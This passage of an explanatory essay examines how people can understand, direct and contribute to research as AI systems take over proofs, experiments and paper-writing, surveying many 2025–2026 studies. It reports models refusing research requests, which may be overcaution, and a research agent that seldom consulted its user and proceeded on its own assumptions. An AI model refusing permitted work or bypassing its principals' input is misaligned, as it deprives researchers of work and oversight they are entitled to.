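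Slower release produces the same 50 per cent as explanation that keeps pace, but only because 11,000 results stay unpublished, and people understand no more than they did before. Slower release could still help if it gave people time to train more explainers, or if the number of papers was distracting them from careful work.

Choosing better which results to study does not change the overall share that people understand. To get the 80 per cent in the table, suppose that one result in ten is important, so that four years bring 100, 200, 400 and 800 important results. People can study all of them in the first three years and 500 in the fourth, or 1,200 of 1,500. If they had picked results at random, they would have understood only about 200 of the important ones. Selection helps most at the start. The fifth year would bring 1,600 new important results, and the share of all important results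 to date that people understood would fall to 55 per cent.

Outside mathematics, many findings have to wait for an experiment before anyone can explain them, because of the shortage of laboratories that Tomašev and colleagues describe. This delay may give biologists more time than mathematicians get to absorb results.

### What players learned from machines at chess and Go

Older evidence from board games is encouraging. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people what AlphaZero had learned.

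Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that separated its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept the patterns that a weaker network could learn from examples and that were unusual in human games. Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

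Because the final positions were new, the players could not have memorised the answers. But there were only four players, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions. The researchers had also discarded every concept that the weaker network couldn't learn. Their experiment shows that people can learn some of what a machine knows, but it doesn't show how much.

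The evidence from Go covers many more players. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, professionals played better and made more moves that nobody had tried before. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the release of a strong program. They found that play improved most early in the game, and that younger players improved more than older ones.

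Openings are also the easiest part of the game to memorise. A professional who copies a program's first thirty moves may play better without knowing why they work, so the gains could come from a mixture of copying and understanding. An opponent would find out whether she understood the moves by departing from the memorised sequence.

Go players had two advantages that mathematicians may lack. They could run strong programs at home and test other moves, whereas the version of Claude behind the Riemann proof is unreleased. The programs could also evaluate a position in seconds, but a number theorist who thinks she has found the central idea in 76,000 lines of code may need months to find out whether she is right.

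### Learners and experts lose skill differently

Using AI can also leave people less able to do the work needed to understand its results. The evidence is clearest for learners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic gave 52 programmers two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, that half averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on debugging questions.

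Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts generally scored well, while those who let it do the work averaged below 40 per cent. But participants chose how to use it, so the better scores may partly reflect differences between the participants themselves. The study also measured what they remembered soon after a short session, so it provides little evidence about effects over a career.

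In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than students who practised without AI, but did 17 per cent worse than that group in a later exam where AI wasn't allowed. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers solved 127 per cent more practice problems correctly than the group without AI, and did about as well in the exam.

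The hints are good news for AI teachers, but the researchers had given the second chatbot the correct solutions and advice from teachers about common mistakes. A proof that no human understands doesn't come with such advice, so somebody would first have to work out what students are likely to get wrong.

Experts already have the skill, so they can lose it only through disuse. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they performed without AI. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of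 the drop.

If the effect is real, regular practice without AI might reverse it, and hospitals can detect it by measuring what doctors find unaided. The damage to learners is harder to notice, because a profession could look healthy for twenty years while its older members still knew how to check machine results. The problem would become apparent only as those members retired. None of these three studies involved research scientists, but a doctoral student learning to read proofs is in much the same position as a programmer learning a library. Protecting the student's training matters more than making every senior mathematician do calculations by hand.

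### Illusions of understanding

People may not notice that they have stopped understanding. Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett describe three ways this could happen in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). Scientists may believe they understand something more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may treat an AI system as having no point of view, although its training data and builders gave it one.

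Mathematicians could fall into each of these. Someone who reads a fluent AI summary of the Riemann proof may feel she has grasped it until a student asks why one step is necessary. A whole field may believe it has surveyed the important questions when it has surveyed only those that are easy to state in Lean. And because the kernel checks every proof by the same rules, people may assume that the system also chose which theorems to prove without bias.

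Messeri and Crockett's paper presents no experiment, but the Turkish study lends its argument some support. The students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. Asking researchers whether they understand a machine's result is therefore a poor test. A better one would be to give them a version with a mistake in it and see whether they find the mistake.

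Groups can have the same illusion. Suppose 76 mathematicians each mastered 1,000 lines of the shortened Riemann proof. Together they would understand every line, but if nobody could explain how the parts fit together, nobody would know why the hypothesis was true. Heidari and Mohseni draw on a similar warning, that the idea of group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. For the group to understand the proof, some members have to connect what the others know.

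### Explainers, curators and teachers

An explainer's job is to connect those parts. She has to know the field well enough to recognise what is new, and Lean well enough to compare a written account with the code. AI systems can help with both. When Hansen's team asked GPT-6 Astra about the suspicious lemma, it identified the discrepancy in about three and a half minutes. But the team had told it which lemma to look at, and still needed to check the answer by hand. An explainer also has to decide which steps deserve a reader's attention. Gómez-Serrano says OpenAI's paper failed to do this.

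A curator decides which results deserve an explainer's time. He would look for results that many other results depend on, combine those that share an idea, and check that each formal statement matches what people meant by it. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) points out that no machine certifies that last step. The curator can start from an AI ranking, but he needs to know enough to overrule it, or the ranking will determine which results people come to understand.

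The teacher's role is to make sure there will be explainers and curators in thirty years. Heidari and Mohseni cite Michael Polanyi's view that science is a tradition that includes skills nobody can fully write down. If he is right, a perfect archive of explanations would not be enough, and students would have to practise alongside people who have those skills. The experiments suggest that students also need to do some work unaided and teachers should test them without AI.

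These jobs are more substantial than approving a machine's output, but nobody has worked out how to pay for them. Collas says that establishing correctness is now the easier half of the work. Researchers must spend years on the harder half, which includes reading a proof, relating it to other mathematics, repairing it and teaching it. Universities hire and promote people mostly for new theorems, so a young mathematician who spends three years explaining Claude's theorems may have trouble finding a job.

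AI companies may have their own reason to pay for explanations. According to Collas, people in the industry report that training models on published mathematics worked less well than expected, and that companies had to commission new material from mathematicians. So explanations that help people may also help models. That demand could disappear once the models write better explanations themselves, so it is a weak basis for a profession.

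### Understanding or testimony

Suppose an AI system becomes the best explainer of its own results. A student who simply believes its explanation is relying only on testimony. To understand the result, she has to be able to use the explanation without deferring to the system.

Mathematics makes this possible to an unusual degree. If the system gives the polynomial's factorisation as (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), she can multiply the factors to check it, and then she no longer has to trust the system. It wouldn't matter if the Lean code used a different argument, because she would have her own proof and could defend it.

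For a long proof, she will probably check some steps and take others on trust because Lean has confirmed them. The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found then becomes a serious problem, since Lean may have confirmed a different step from the one she accepted. They note that asking an AI system to translate the code back into English doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to check that translation too. She would need to know which parts of the proof she understood and which she had taken on trust.

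In medicine she has to rely on others more. She could understand every sentence of an AI system's explanation of how ripasudil helps retinal cells clear waste, and the explanation might still be false. She would need experiments to find out, and other people or machines would run most of them.

The Riemann proof offers a practical test of understanding. Claude worked out how long the chain of transformations at the centre of the argument had to be. A number theorist who can only report that length, and add that Lean accepts the proof, is relying on testimony. If she can show why a shorter chain would fail, and adapt the method to a related problem without Claude, she understands at least that part of the proof, even though Claude found it first and may have taught it to her.

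## Whether people can direct research they no longer carry out

A number theorist who can adapt Claude's method to a new problem understands the method, but she may have no say in which problem Claude attempts next. People who expect machines to make most discoveries usually leave humans to choose the problems and decide what to do with the answers. They might think humans have better *research taste*, the skill of telling which questions and experiments are worth the effort before anyone knows how they will turn out. Or they might think humans have the right to choose even if they are worse at it. An engineer may know far better than a town council where a bridge would carry the most traffic, but the council still decides whether to build one. If AI systems acquire better taste than people, only the second reason for leaving the choice to humans remains.

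### Whether AI has better taste than experts

AI already does well at designing experiments once someone has supplied the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight problems from AI development, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model. Each model described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to plan the next one. Twenty-four human experts worked the same way without AI help. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 2.3 times less computing to reach the same score (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' advantage on this measure has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. But the problems gave quick feedback, and the models didn't choose them.

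*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments for each and ranked them. Other AI agents attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. A model's top-ranked experiment was the one the judges valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. Taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Only 5 per cent of the experiments opened a new direction. The study had no human comparison, so researchers might have ranked their own ideas no better.

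People have mostly done better than general-purpose models at judging ideas in studies that compare the two. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Over 92 pairs, the best model was right 60 per cent of the time; by the paper's estimate, other researchers would agree with the preferences 77 per cent of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another.

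That could be a test of conformity, since a model with better taste than the whole field would also score badly. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave their worst ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. These ideas were probably weak, though experts can undervalue an idea because it is unfamiliar.

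A model trained on past publishing decisions can predict such decisions better than the people who make them. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, gave models short descriptions of management research and asked which of four tiers of journal had published each study. A small model trained on several thousand earlier examples was right 59.2 per cent of the time. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6 per cent of the time, and general-purpose models averaged 31.1 per cent, little better than guessing. But a journal's rank is not the same as the worth of an idea. A model that learns from past editors will also learn their prejudices, and if journals used it to screen papers, it would apply those prejudices to new research.

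People may also be better than AI models at judging which of their predictions are reliable. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results in the natural sciences, experts correctly predicted 80 per cent of the outcomes they considered predictable and 5 per cent of those they considered unpredictable. Current models could not reliably make this distinction. This kind of judgement helps funders, who can pay for a pilot study when an adviser admits to guessing.

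None of these results shows that people will always be needed to direct research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) points out that people develop research intuition through experience, whereas a model can learn from countless papers. Most of these tests concern AI research itself, so there is little evidence about choosing questions in medicine or the laboratory sciences. It is safer to ask how far people could still direct research if AI were better at choosing questions in every field.

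### An AI that knows what people value

Suppose an AI system had excellent taste in research and knew exactly what people wanted from it. Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that such a system should choose the questions, since it would serve the public better than today's funders do. It could, for example, take account of a farmer with a neglected disease whom no funder has ever consulted.

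Heidari and Mohseni accept that an AI system might know people's values perfectly, but they argue that a research agenda it correctly predicted would still lack the authority of one that people had agreed on. They draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), which holds that deliberation among the people affected, rather than any fact about the world, settles which questions are significant. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction could not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having deliberated and voted.

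One reason to deliberate is that it can change people's minds. Baig and colleagues had researchers score proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then score again. Agreement with other researchers rose from 53 per cent before the discussion to 68 per cent afterwards, though part of the rise came from keeping only the judgements in which researchers were strongly confident. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. An AI system that accurately predicted the first scores would have predicted some opinions that researchers gave up after discussion.

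A perfect machine could also predict the revised opinions, so Heidari and Mohseni's reply has to rest on authority. The comparison with elections is persuasive here. The losers of an election have reason to accept the result because they had a vote, could try to persuade others and will get another chance. A forecast gives them none of these reasons, and they couldn't confirm it was right without holding the election.

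Most research agendas, though, do not come from anything like an election, which weakens the comparison. Funding panels, ministries and company boards choose the questions, usually with little input from the people affected. If an AI system replaced a board that had never consulted patients, it would not bypass any public deliberation, and it might bring the agenda closer to what patients would have asked for.

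Heidari and Mohseni answer that this is a reason to include more people in deliberation, not to replace it. That is a good aim, but it doesn't help a patient whose disease gets no money while she waits for a fairer process. Public funders have some authority, because elected governments can replace the people who run them. A company's board has authority over its own money, but that gives it no right to set priorities for everyone else. Until more people can take part, the best use of a machine that can identify what the public wants may be to embarrass the current decision-makers. If it showed that people would put malaria far above hair loss, a funder who did the opposite would have to explain why. Heidari and Mohseni would welcome this, since they want AI to combine people's preferences and propose agendas.

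People might also deliberate and then vote to let the machine choose. Its choices would have some authority, like an appointed official's, as long as people could take back the power to choose. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this for routine choices, but not for setting research priorities or deciding what major findings mean.

### When choosing becomes approving

A person can hold all the authority and still decide very little if someone or something else has narrowed the options. Information theory gives a rough measure of this in *bits*, where each bit of selection halves the number of options. Picking one question out of 10,000 takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. If an AI system ranks the questions and a scientist picks one of its top ten, she contributes log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, and the system contributes the other ten, about three-quarters of the selection.

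She supplies 3.3 bits only if she is equally likely to pick any of the ten suggestions. If she takes the top one 90% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the rest, she supplies about 0.8 bits on average.

The measure can also make her role look too small. Perhaps 9,900 of the questions were trivial variations she would have rejected at a glance, so the system saved her time without making any decision she cared about. Or she may have written the ranking criteria, in which case much of the system's share is hers. Bits also don't measure how much a choice matters. Choosing between malaria and hair loss takes one bit, and so does choosing between two nearly identical malaria drugs. The calculation is therefore a reason to suspect that she has little control, but it doesn't prove it. A better test is whether someone with different priorities would have received a different top ten, which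 is what the tracking condition for meaningful control requires.

Some systems narrow the list of possible experiments before anyone sees it. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, built models that predict which of an agent's candidate experiments are worth the computing time. Adding such a model raised a research agent's average score on a set of machine-learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 if the model could run small pilot experiments first. But a person who reads only the results never learns which experiments the system dropped.

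Speed also makes research harder for people to direct. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) studies FARS, a research system that ran for 417 hours from 12 February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers, one about every two and a half hours. A scientist who spent one working day on each paper would need about eight months to read what FARS wrote in less than three weeks. Pal and Mueller's software helps people decide which papers to inspect, but it relies partly on scores from an automated reviewer, so people who follow those scores let another machine direct their attention. The reviewer put about three-quarters of the first 103 papers in the same middle band.

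#### Deferring to the machine

Even with a short list and enough time, people may go along with a suggestion because they have already seen it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, or *automation bias* when the suggestion comes from a machine that people trust too readily. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80 and 20 per cent.

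If AI makes fewer mistakes than radiologists in reading mammograms, deferring to it will usually help patients. Deferring to it on research priorities is harder to defend. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong to follow the AI, but no test can show that a funding panel would have chosen differently if it had discussed its priorities before seeing the AI's list. The panel could guard against the list's influence by writing its own shortlist first. Heidari and Mohseni recommend a similar order for interpreting results.

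#### Whether the agent asks

Research agents could help people direct research by asking for guidance when a decision depends on what people want. In *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent running on GPT-5-mini would do this as it took ten research projects from idea to report. In one version, the agent had a tool for asking the user questions, and its instructions encouraged it to seek feedback. It asked only one question across all ten projects. When resources it needed were missing, it tended to make an assumption and carry on.

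When Emami and colleagues told the agent to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions. Most were requests to evaluate its work, and a quarter were requests for guidance, such as which of several options the user preferred. Its average score fell from 0.39 with no question tool to 0.24. An automatic prompt, not a human, answered each question by telling the agent to continue, so the result doesn't show that human advice makes research worse. The test was also small, and it used a modest model, so newer agents may be better at knowing when to ask.

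Most AI research systems give people few chances to intervene. Emami and colleagues reviewed how these systems take human feedback and found that the most common design lets a person set the goal and then judge the finished work. Only a handful let someone interrupt and redirect the research at any point. A scientist using the common design can reject a paper about the wrong question, but only after the system has spent money producing it.

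### Fewer topics without anyone deciding

The direction of a whole field can also change without anyone choosing it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent of the total. A second model placed every paper in an abstract space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then measured how widely samples of papers that used AI, and samples of other papers, spread across this space.

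The median range of topics was 4.63 per cent narrower for the AI papers than for the non-AI papers. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. Papers that followed up the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less than papers that followed up the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of researchers who work on the same popular topic without engaging with each other. The best explanation they found was the supply of data. AI work clustered where data were plentiful, while a topic's original impact and its priority for funders were almost unrelated to how much researchers used AI to study it. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, which offer less data, could be neglected.

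The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, which is too few to have had that effect. Hao and colleagues say that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and scientists who already worked on data-rich topics may have been quicker to adopt AI. Most of the data predate large language models, and the study leaves out mathematics and computer science.

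*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, since it links AI use to more novel papers. Both findings could be true. If a hundred biologists each apply a different new method to the same large protein dataset, every paper may be novel while the papers together cover very little of biology.

Research agents could make the clustering worse. For one of the papers in Kanke's test, the four larger models all listed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in teams. If every laboratory asked one of those models what to do next, they might all start with the same experiment, even though none of them had decided that the field should go in that direction. This narrowing is relatively easy to reverse, because a funder can set money aside for questions that have little data, and a future system could deliberately vary its suggestions.

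### When a few companies pick the problems

When a few companies own the strongest research systems, very few people decide what those systems work on. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of how four leading AI companies used agents internally. METR saw no sign that these companies let the agents set their research priorities or budgets. So people still directed the research, but they were the companies' own employees.

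When OpenAI decided to spend millions of dollars of computing on the Millennium problems, its staff used real authority over research but had to answer only to the company. Mathematicians had never agreed on which problem should come next, or whether a machine should solve it while people were making progress, so the decision went beyond the agenda they had set by picking the problems decades earlier. They also had no say in whether that much computing should go to medicine instead, where it might do more good.

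Heidari and Mohseni warn that if science depends on a few AI companies, those companies' design choices will make some questions easier to pursue than others. A company might train its model thoroughly on protein data and hardly at all on soil ecology, because drug companies pay more than ecologists. Ambitious students might then drift away from soil ecology, even though nobody had forbidden it.

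AI companies sometimes influence research more directly, when their models or services refuse requests. Jaffe and Sherburn could test Opus 5.5 on only seven of their eight problems because it refused to work on the other. In Kanke's study, Anthropic's service refused requests from one Opus 5.5 agent working on one of the papers before the agent had proposed any experiments. Companies have good reasons to block some kinds of research, and either refusal may have been a sensible precaution or a mistake. But the company decides what to block, and a researcher who disagrees has to find another model.

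Competition among AI companies gives researchers some protection, since they can switch to a company with different rules. It protects the public less, because a patient who wants more research on her disease usually isn't the company's customer, and she can't vote for its board.

### Deciding what happens to an invention

A discovery doesn't settle what people should do with it, and how much the people affected can decide depends on the invention.

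| Invention | Who decides whether to develop or release it | Who can refuse it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A drug | The company that owns it, then regulators | Doctors and patients |
| A soil microbe that spreads | The developer, and governments if the law requires a permit | Almost nobody, once it has spread |
| A mathematical proof | Whoever has the proof | Nobody can withdraw it, though people can choose not to use it |
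| Instructions for making a dangerous virus | Whoever runs the system that produced them | Nobody, once they are public |

Patients can individually refuse a drug, so society can let a company develop it first and debate it later. Farmers downwind of a spreading microbe can't refuse exposure to it, so the public has to be able to refuse inventions that nobody can recall before they are released. If even publishing the instructions would be dangerous, the decision has to come before the search, when someone tells the AI system what it may look for.

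Companies also reject inventions without telling anyone. If an AI system found 100 promising drugs and its owner developed only the five most profitable, the public would not know about the other 95, some of which might treat diseases of the poor. People who want to direct the use of discoveries therefore need a way to request development as well as prevent it, and they need to know which discoveries have been made.

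People can have power over an invention they did not make, as regulators do. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was too weak. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. During the delay, doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in 1962.

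### What makes directing a real job

Kelsey had standards to judge by, the power to say no, and enough time, which she had to fight for. People who direct automated research need the same things, and they do two kinds of job. A *director* works with the research system, setting its aims, limiting its budget and deciding which of its proposals to follow. She needs to know the field well enough to notice when the proposals are bad. A *public decision-maker*, such as a regulator, a legislator or a member of a citizens' panel, decides which aims deserve support and whether society should use the results. This job mainly requires a clear account of the options and their likely effects on people.

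People have to set standards for research before they see the results. If a health ministry decides in advance that a treatment must be cheap enough for rural clinics, it can reject an impressive drug that costs $50,000. If it waits until an AI system has found the drug, it may be impressed enough to change what it was looking for. But research sometimes turns up things that nobody thought to want, so people should be able to revise a standard if they do so openly and give their reasons. Heidari and Mohseni ask for the same openness when people overrule an AI system's proposal, so that others can challenge a decision that was biased or served narrow interests.

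To direct research, scientists must be able to reject an AI system's whole list of proposals and ask for a different one. A scientist whose grant runs out if she rejects this month's proposals has no practical power to refuse them. She also needs to see what the system left out to judge the list well.

Directors could check whether a system is discarding questions they would want to pursue by reading a random sample of the rejects. Suppose the system discards 9,990 of 10,000 questions and a panel reads 50 of them. If the panel would have kept 5 per cent of the discarded questions, it has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one in the sample. If it would have kept only 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 39 per cent, so the method detects frequent mistakes much more reliably than rare ones.

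Time is the hardest condition to meet when a system can write a paper every few hours. In 1962 Congress changed the law that had put Kelsey under pressure, so that a company could no longer sell a new drug just because the agency had failed to object in time. Research institutions could adopt the same rule for costly or irreversible steps, such as starting a trial in patients or releasing a microbe. The system could keep generating ideas at full speed, but a named person would have to approve each of these steps before it happened. That would cause delays, and some people would die as a result. It would also give institutions a reason to hire more people who can make these decisions.

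## Whether human work in research stays useful

A rule that a named person must approve every clinical trial creates jobs whether or not the research needs the people who hold them. The research needs them only if its results would be worse, slower or more expensive without their work. AI systems can remove that need one task at a time, and outside mathematics they have taken over some tasks much faster than others.

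### What people did in the *Nature* studies

Robin and Co-Scientist, the two systems described in *Nature* in May 2026, left similar work to people. The scientists using Robin chose the disease and ran the experiments. They also had to turn its outlines into usable protocols, because it could not yet write precise ones. Robin also depended on earlier laboratory work. Ghareeb and colleagues traced its first successful drug to a single paper that had already shown that the drug helped retinal cells from human donors. FutureHouse (2025) reports that Robin also proposed KL001, an experimental drug that nobody had suggested for the disease.

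Co-Scientist's agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rework the best. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) first used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. People drew up the list of 2,300 approved drugs it could consider. Oncologists then reviewed its thirty top-ranked candidates and picked five for laboratory tests, in which three worked against leukaemia cells.

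In a second round, Co-Scientist had no expert feedback and had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts selected its top three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against a non-cancerous cell line. But two other types of leukaemia cell were less sensitive to it than the non-cancerous cells were, so a dose strong enough to treat them might do more harm than good. Only the experiments revealed this. (The drop from three in five to one in three doesn't show that the oncologists' advice helped, since the second task was harder and both samples are tiny.)

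An AI system may have chosen drugs for liver fibrosis, a scarring disease, better than an expert did. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two drugs based on his reading and decades of experience, while the AI system, Co-Scientist, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. That could easily be luck, because if exactly two of the five drugs work, a random pick of three would include both 30 per cent of the time. But if the pattern holds up, Peltz's laboratory contributed more to the result than his choice of drugs did.

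José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of genetic elements spreads antibiotic resistance between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist took two days to list five possible explanations, and the first was the team's own unpublished one, that the elements acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new hosts. Starting with that idea could have saved the team years, but only the team's experiments showed that it was right.

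These trials are all small, and MIT has disavowed the 2024 study of AI in a materials laboratory that seemed to offer larger-scale evidence.

### Research projects without researchers

Research on AI is mostly done on computers, so it shows what people are still needed for when physical work isn't the obstacle. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike the data it was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

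The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their two papers. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, gave them an extra day and asked for a more readable draft. The researchers scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. But the agents treated fatal objections much like minor ones, and added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments.

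Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to nearly all the same failures, but companies have since released stronger models. The study therefore shows what people could still do better in mid-2026, but not how long that will last.

In economics, *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a person only chooses a question from the system's list and decides whether to publish the paper. Of 14 runs, 12 produced a complete manuscript with no other human help. When the system examined a dataset before proposing questions about it, 87 per cent of the questions were answerable, compared with 41 per cent when it did not. The system had taken over a check that a supervisor would normally make. But another AI agent scored the manuscripts,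 and as the two rejected papers show, a complete manuscript may still be bad research.

### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI say that AI does a growing part of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate how much of the work Claude had led.

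In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

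Outsiders can't easily verify such claims. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page safety report doesn't mention this.

The companies' claims could be accurate even though the agents' papers were poor. Much of an AI company's research consists of improving a number, such as a model's score or its speed, and agents can try one change after another until the number improves. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is more open-ended than that. If most of it isn't, agents could lead a large share of the research and still be bad at deciding what would answer a new question.

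### What experts expected to stay human

In spring 2026, mathematicians and AI researchers met at Stanford to discuss the future of mathematics. That February, Google DeepMind's Aletheia had solved six of ten unpublished research problems within a week. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) reports a rough consensus among the participants that three of the hardest tasks still fell to humans: defining the right concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding which questions matter.

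By December, AI systems had claimed answers to some of the most famous questions in mathematics, but the consensus had mostly survived, since people had still chosen the big questions. It is harder to judge who came up with the new concepts. A physicist working with GPT-6 Astra produced the candidate theory of quantum gravity, and the Riemann proof may contain a new idea that nobody has yet extracted.

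No machine had done people's understanding for them, but people did not always understand the new results themselves. Terence Tao told the symposium that a proof should be measured by whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions. By that measure, mathematicians had not yet understood the Riemann proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that people might outsource thinking within a few years but could never outsource understanding. Less than five months later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof with a paper that experts struggled to learn from.

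Another prediction already looks weaker. Leo de Moura, who co-founded the Lean project, said that checking whether formal statements match a paper's meaning would remain a human activity. People found the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, but Astra could identify it within minutes once they had pointed it to the right lemma.

Kirgis and colleagues recorded expert predictions before their experiment, which makes the predictions easier to score. Of 12 collaborators, 10 expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and they were right. But 9 of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. So experts can be right about what AI is bad at in general and still underestimate how much of the work it can do.

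In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, a philosopher makes the stronger claim that AI may never be able to automate science, partly because models can learn only from human scientists. Robin's reliance on a single earlier paper fits this description. But reliance on past research doesn't create work for researchers today, and Robin could use that paper without its authors' involvement.

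### Comparative advantage

Economists have a reason to expect that people will still have useful work even if machines are better at everything. Under the principle of *comparative advantage*, each worker, human or machine, should do the task that requires giving up the least output elsewhere.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 conjectures or 50 checks, while a mathematician can make 1 conjecture or 5 checks. The system is better at both. But in the time one check takes, the system could make two conjectures, while she could make only a fifth of one. If a project needs five checks, she can do them in an hour while the system makes 100 conjectures. If they swapped jobs, the system would spend six minutes on the checks and make 90 conjectures in the rest of the hour, and she would add one, for a total of 91. The project therefore gets nine more conjectures if she does the checks.

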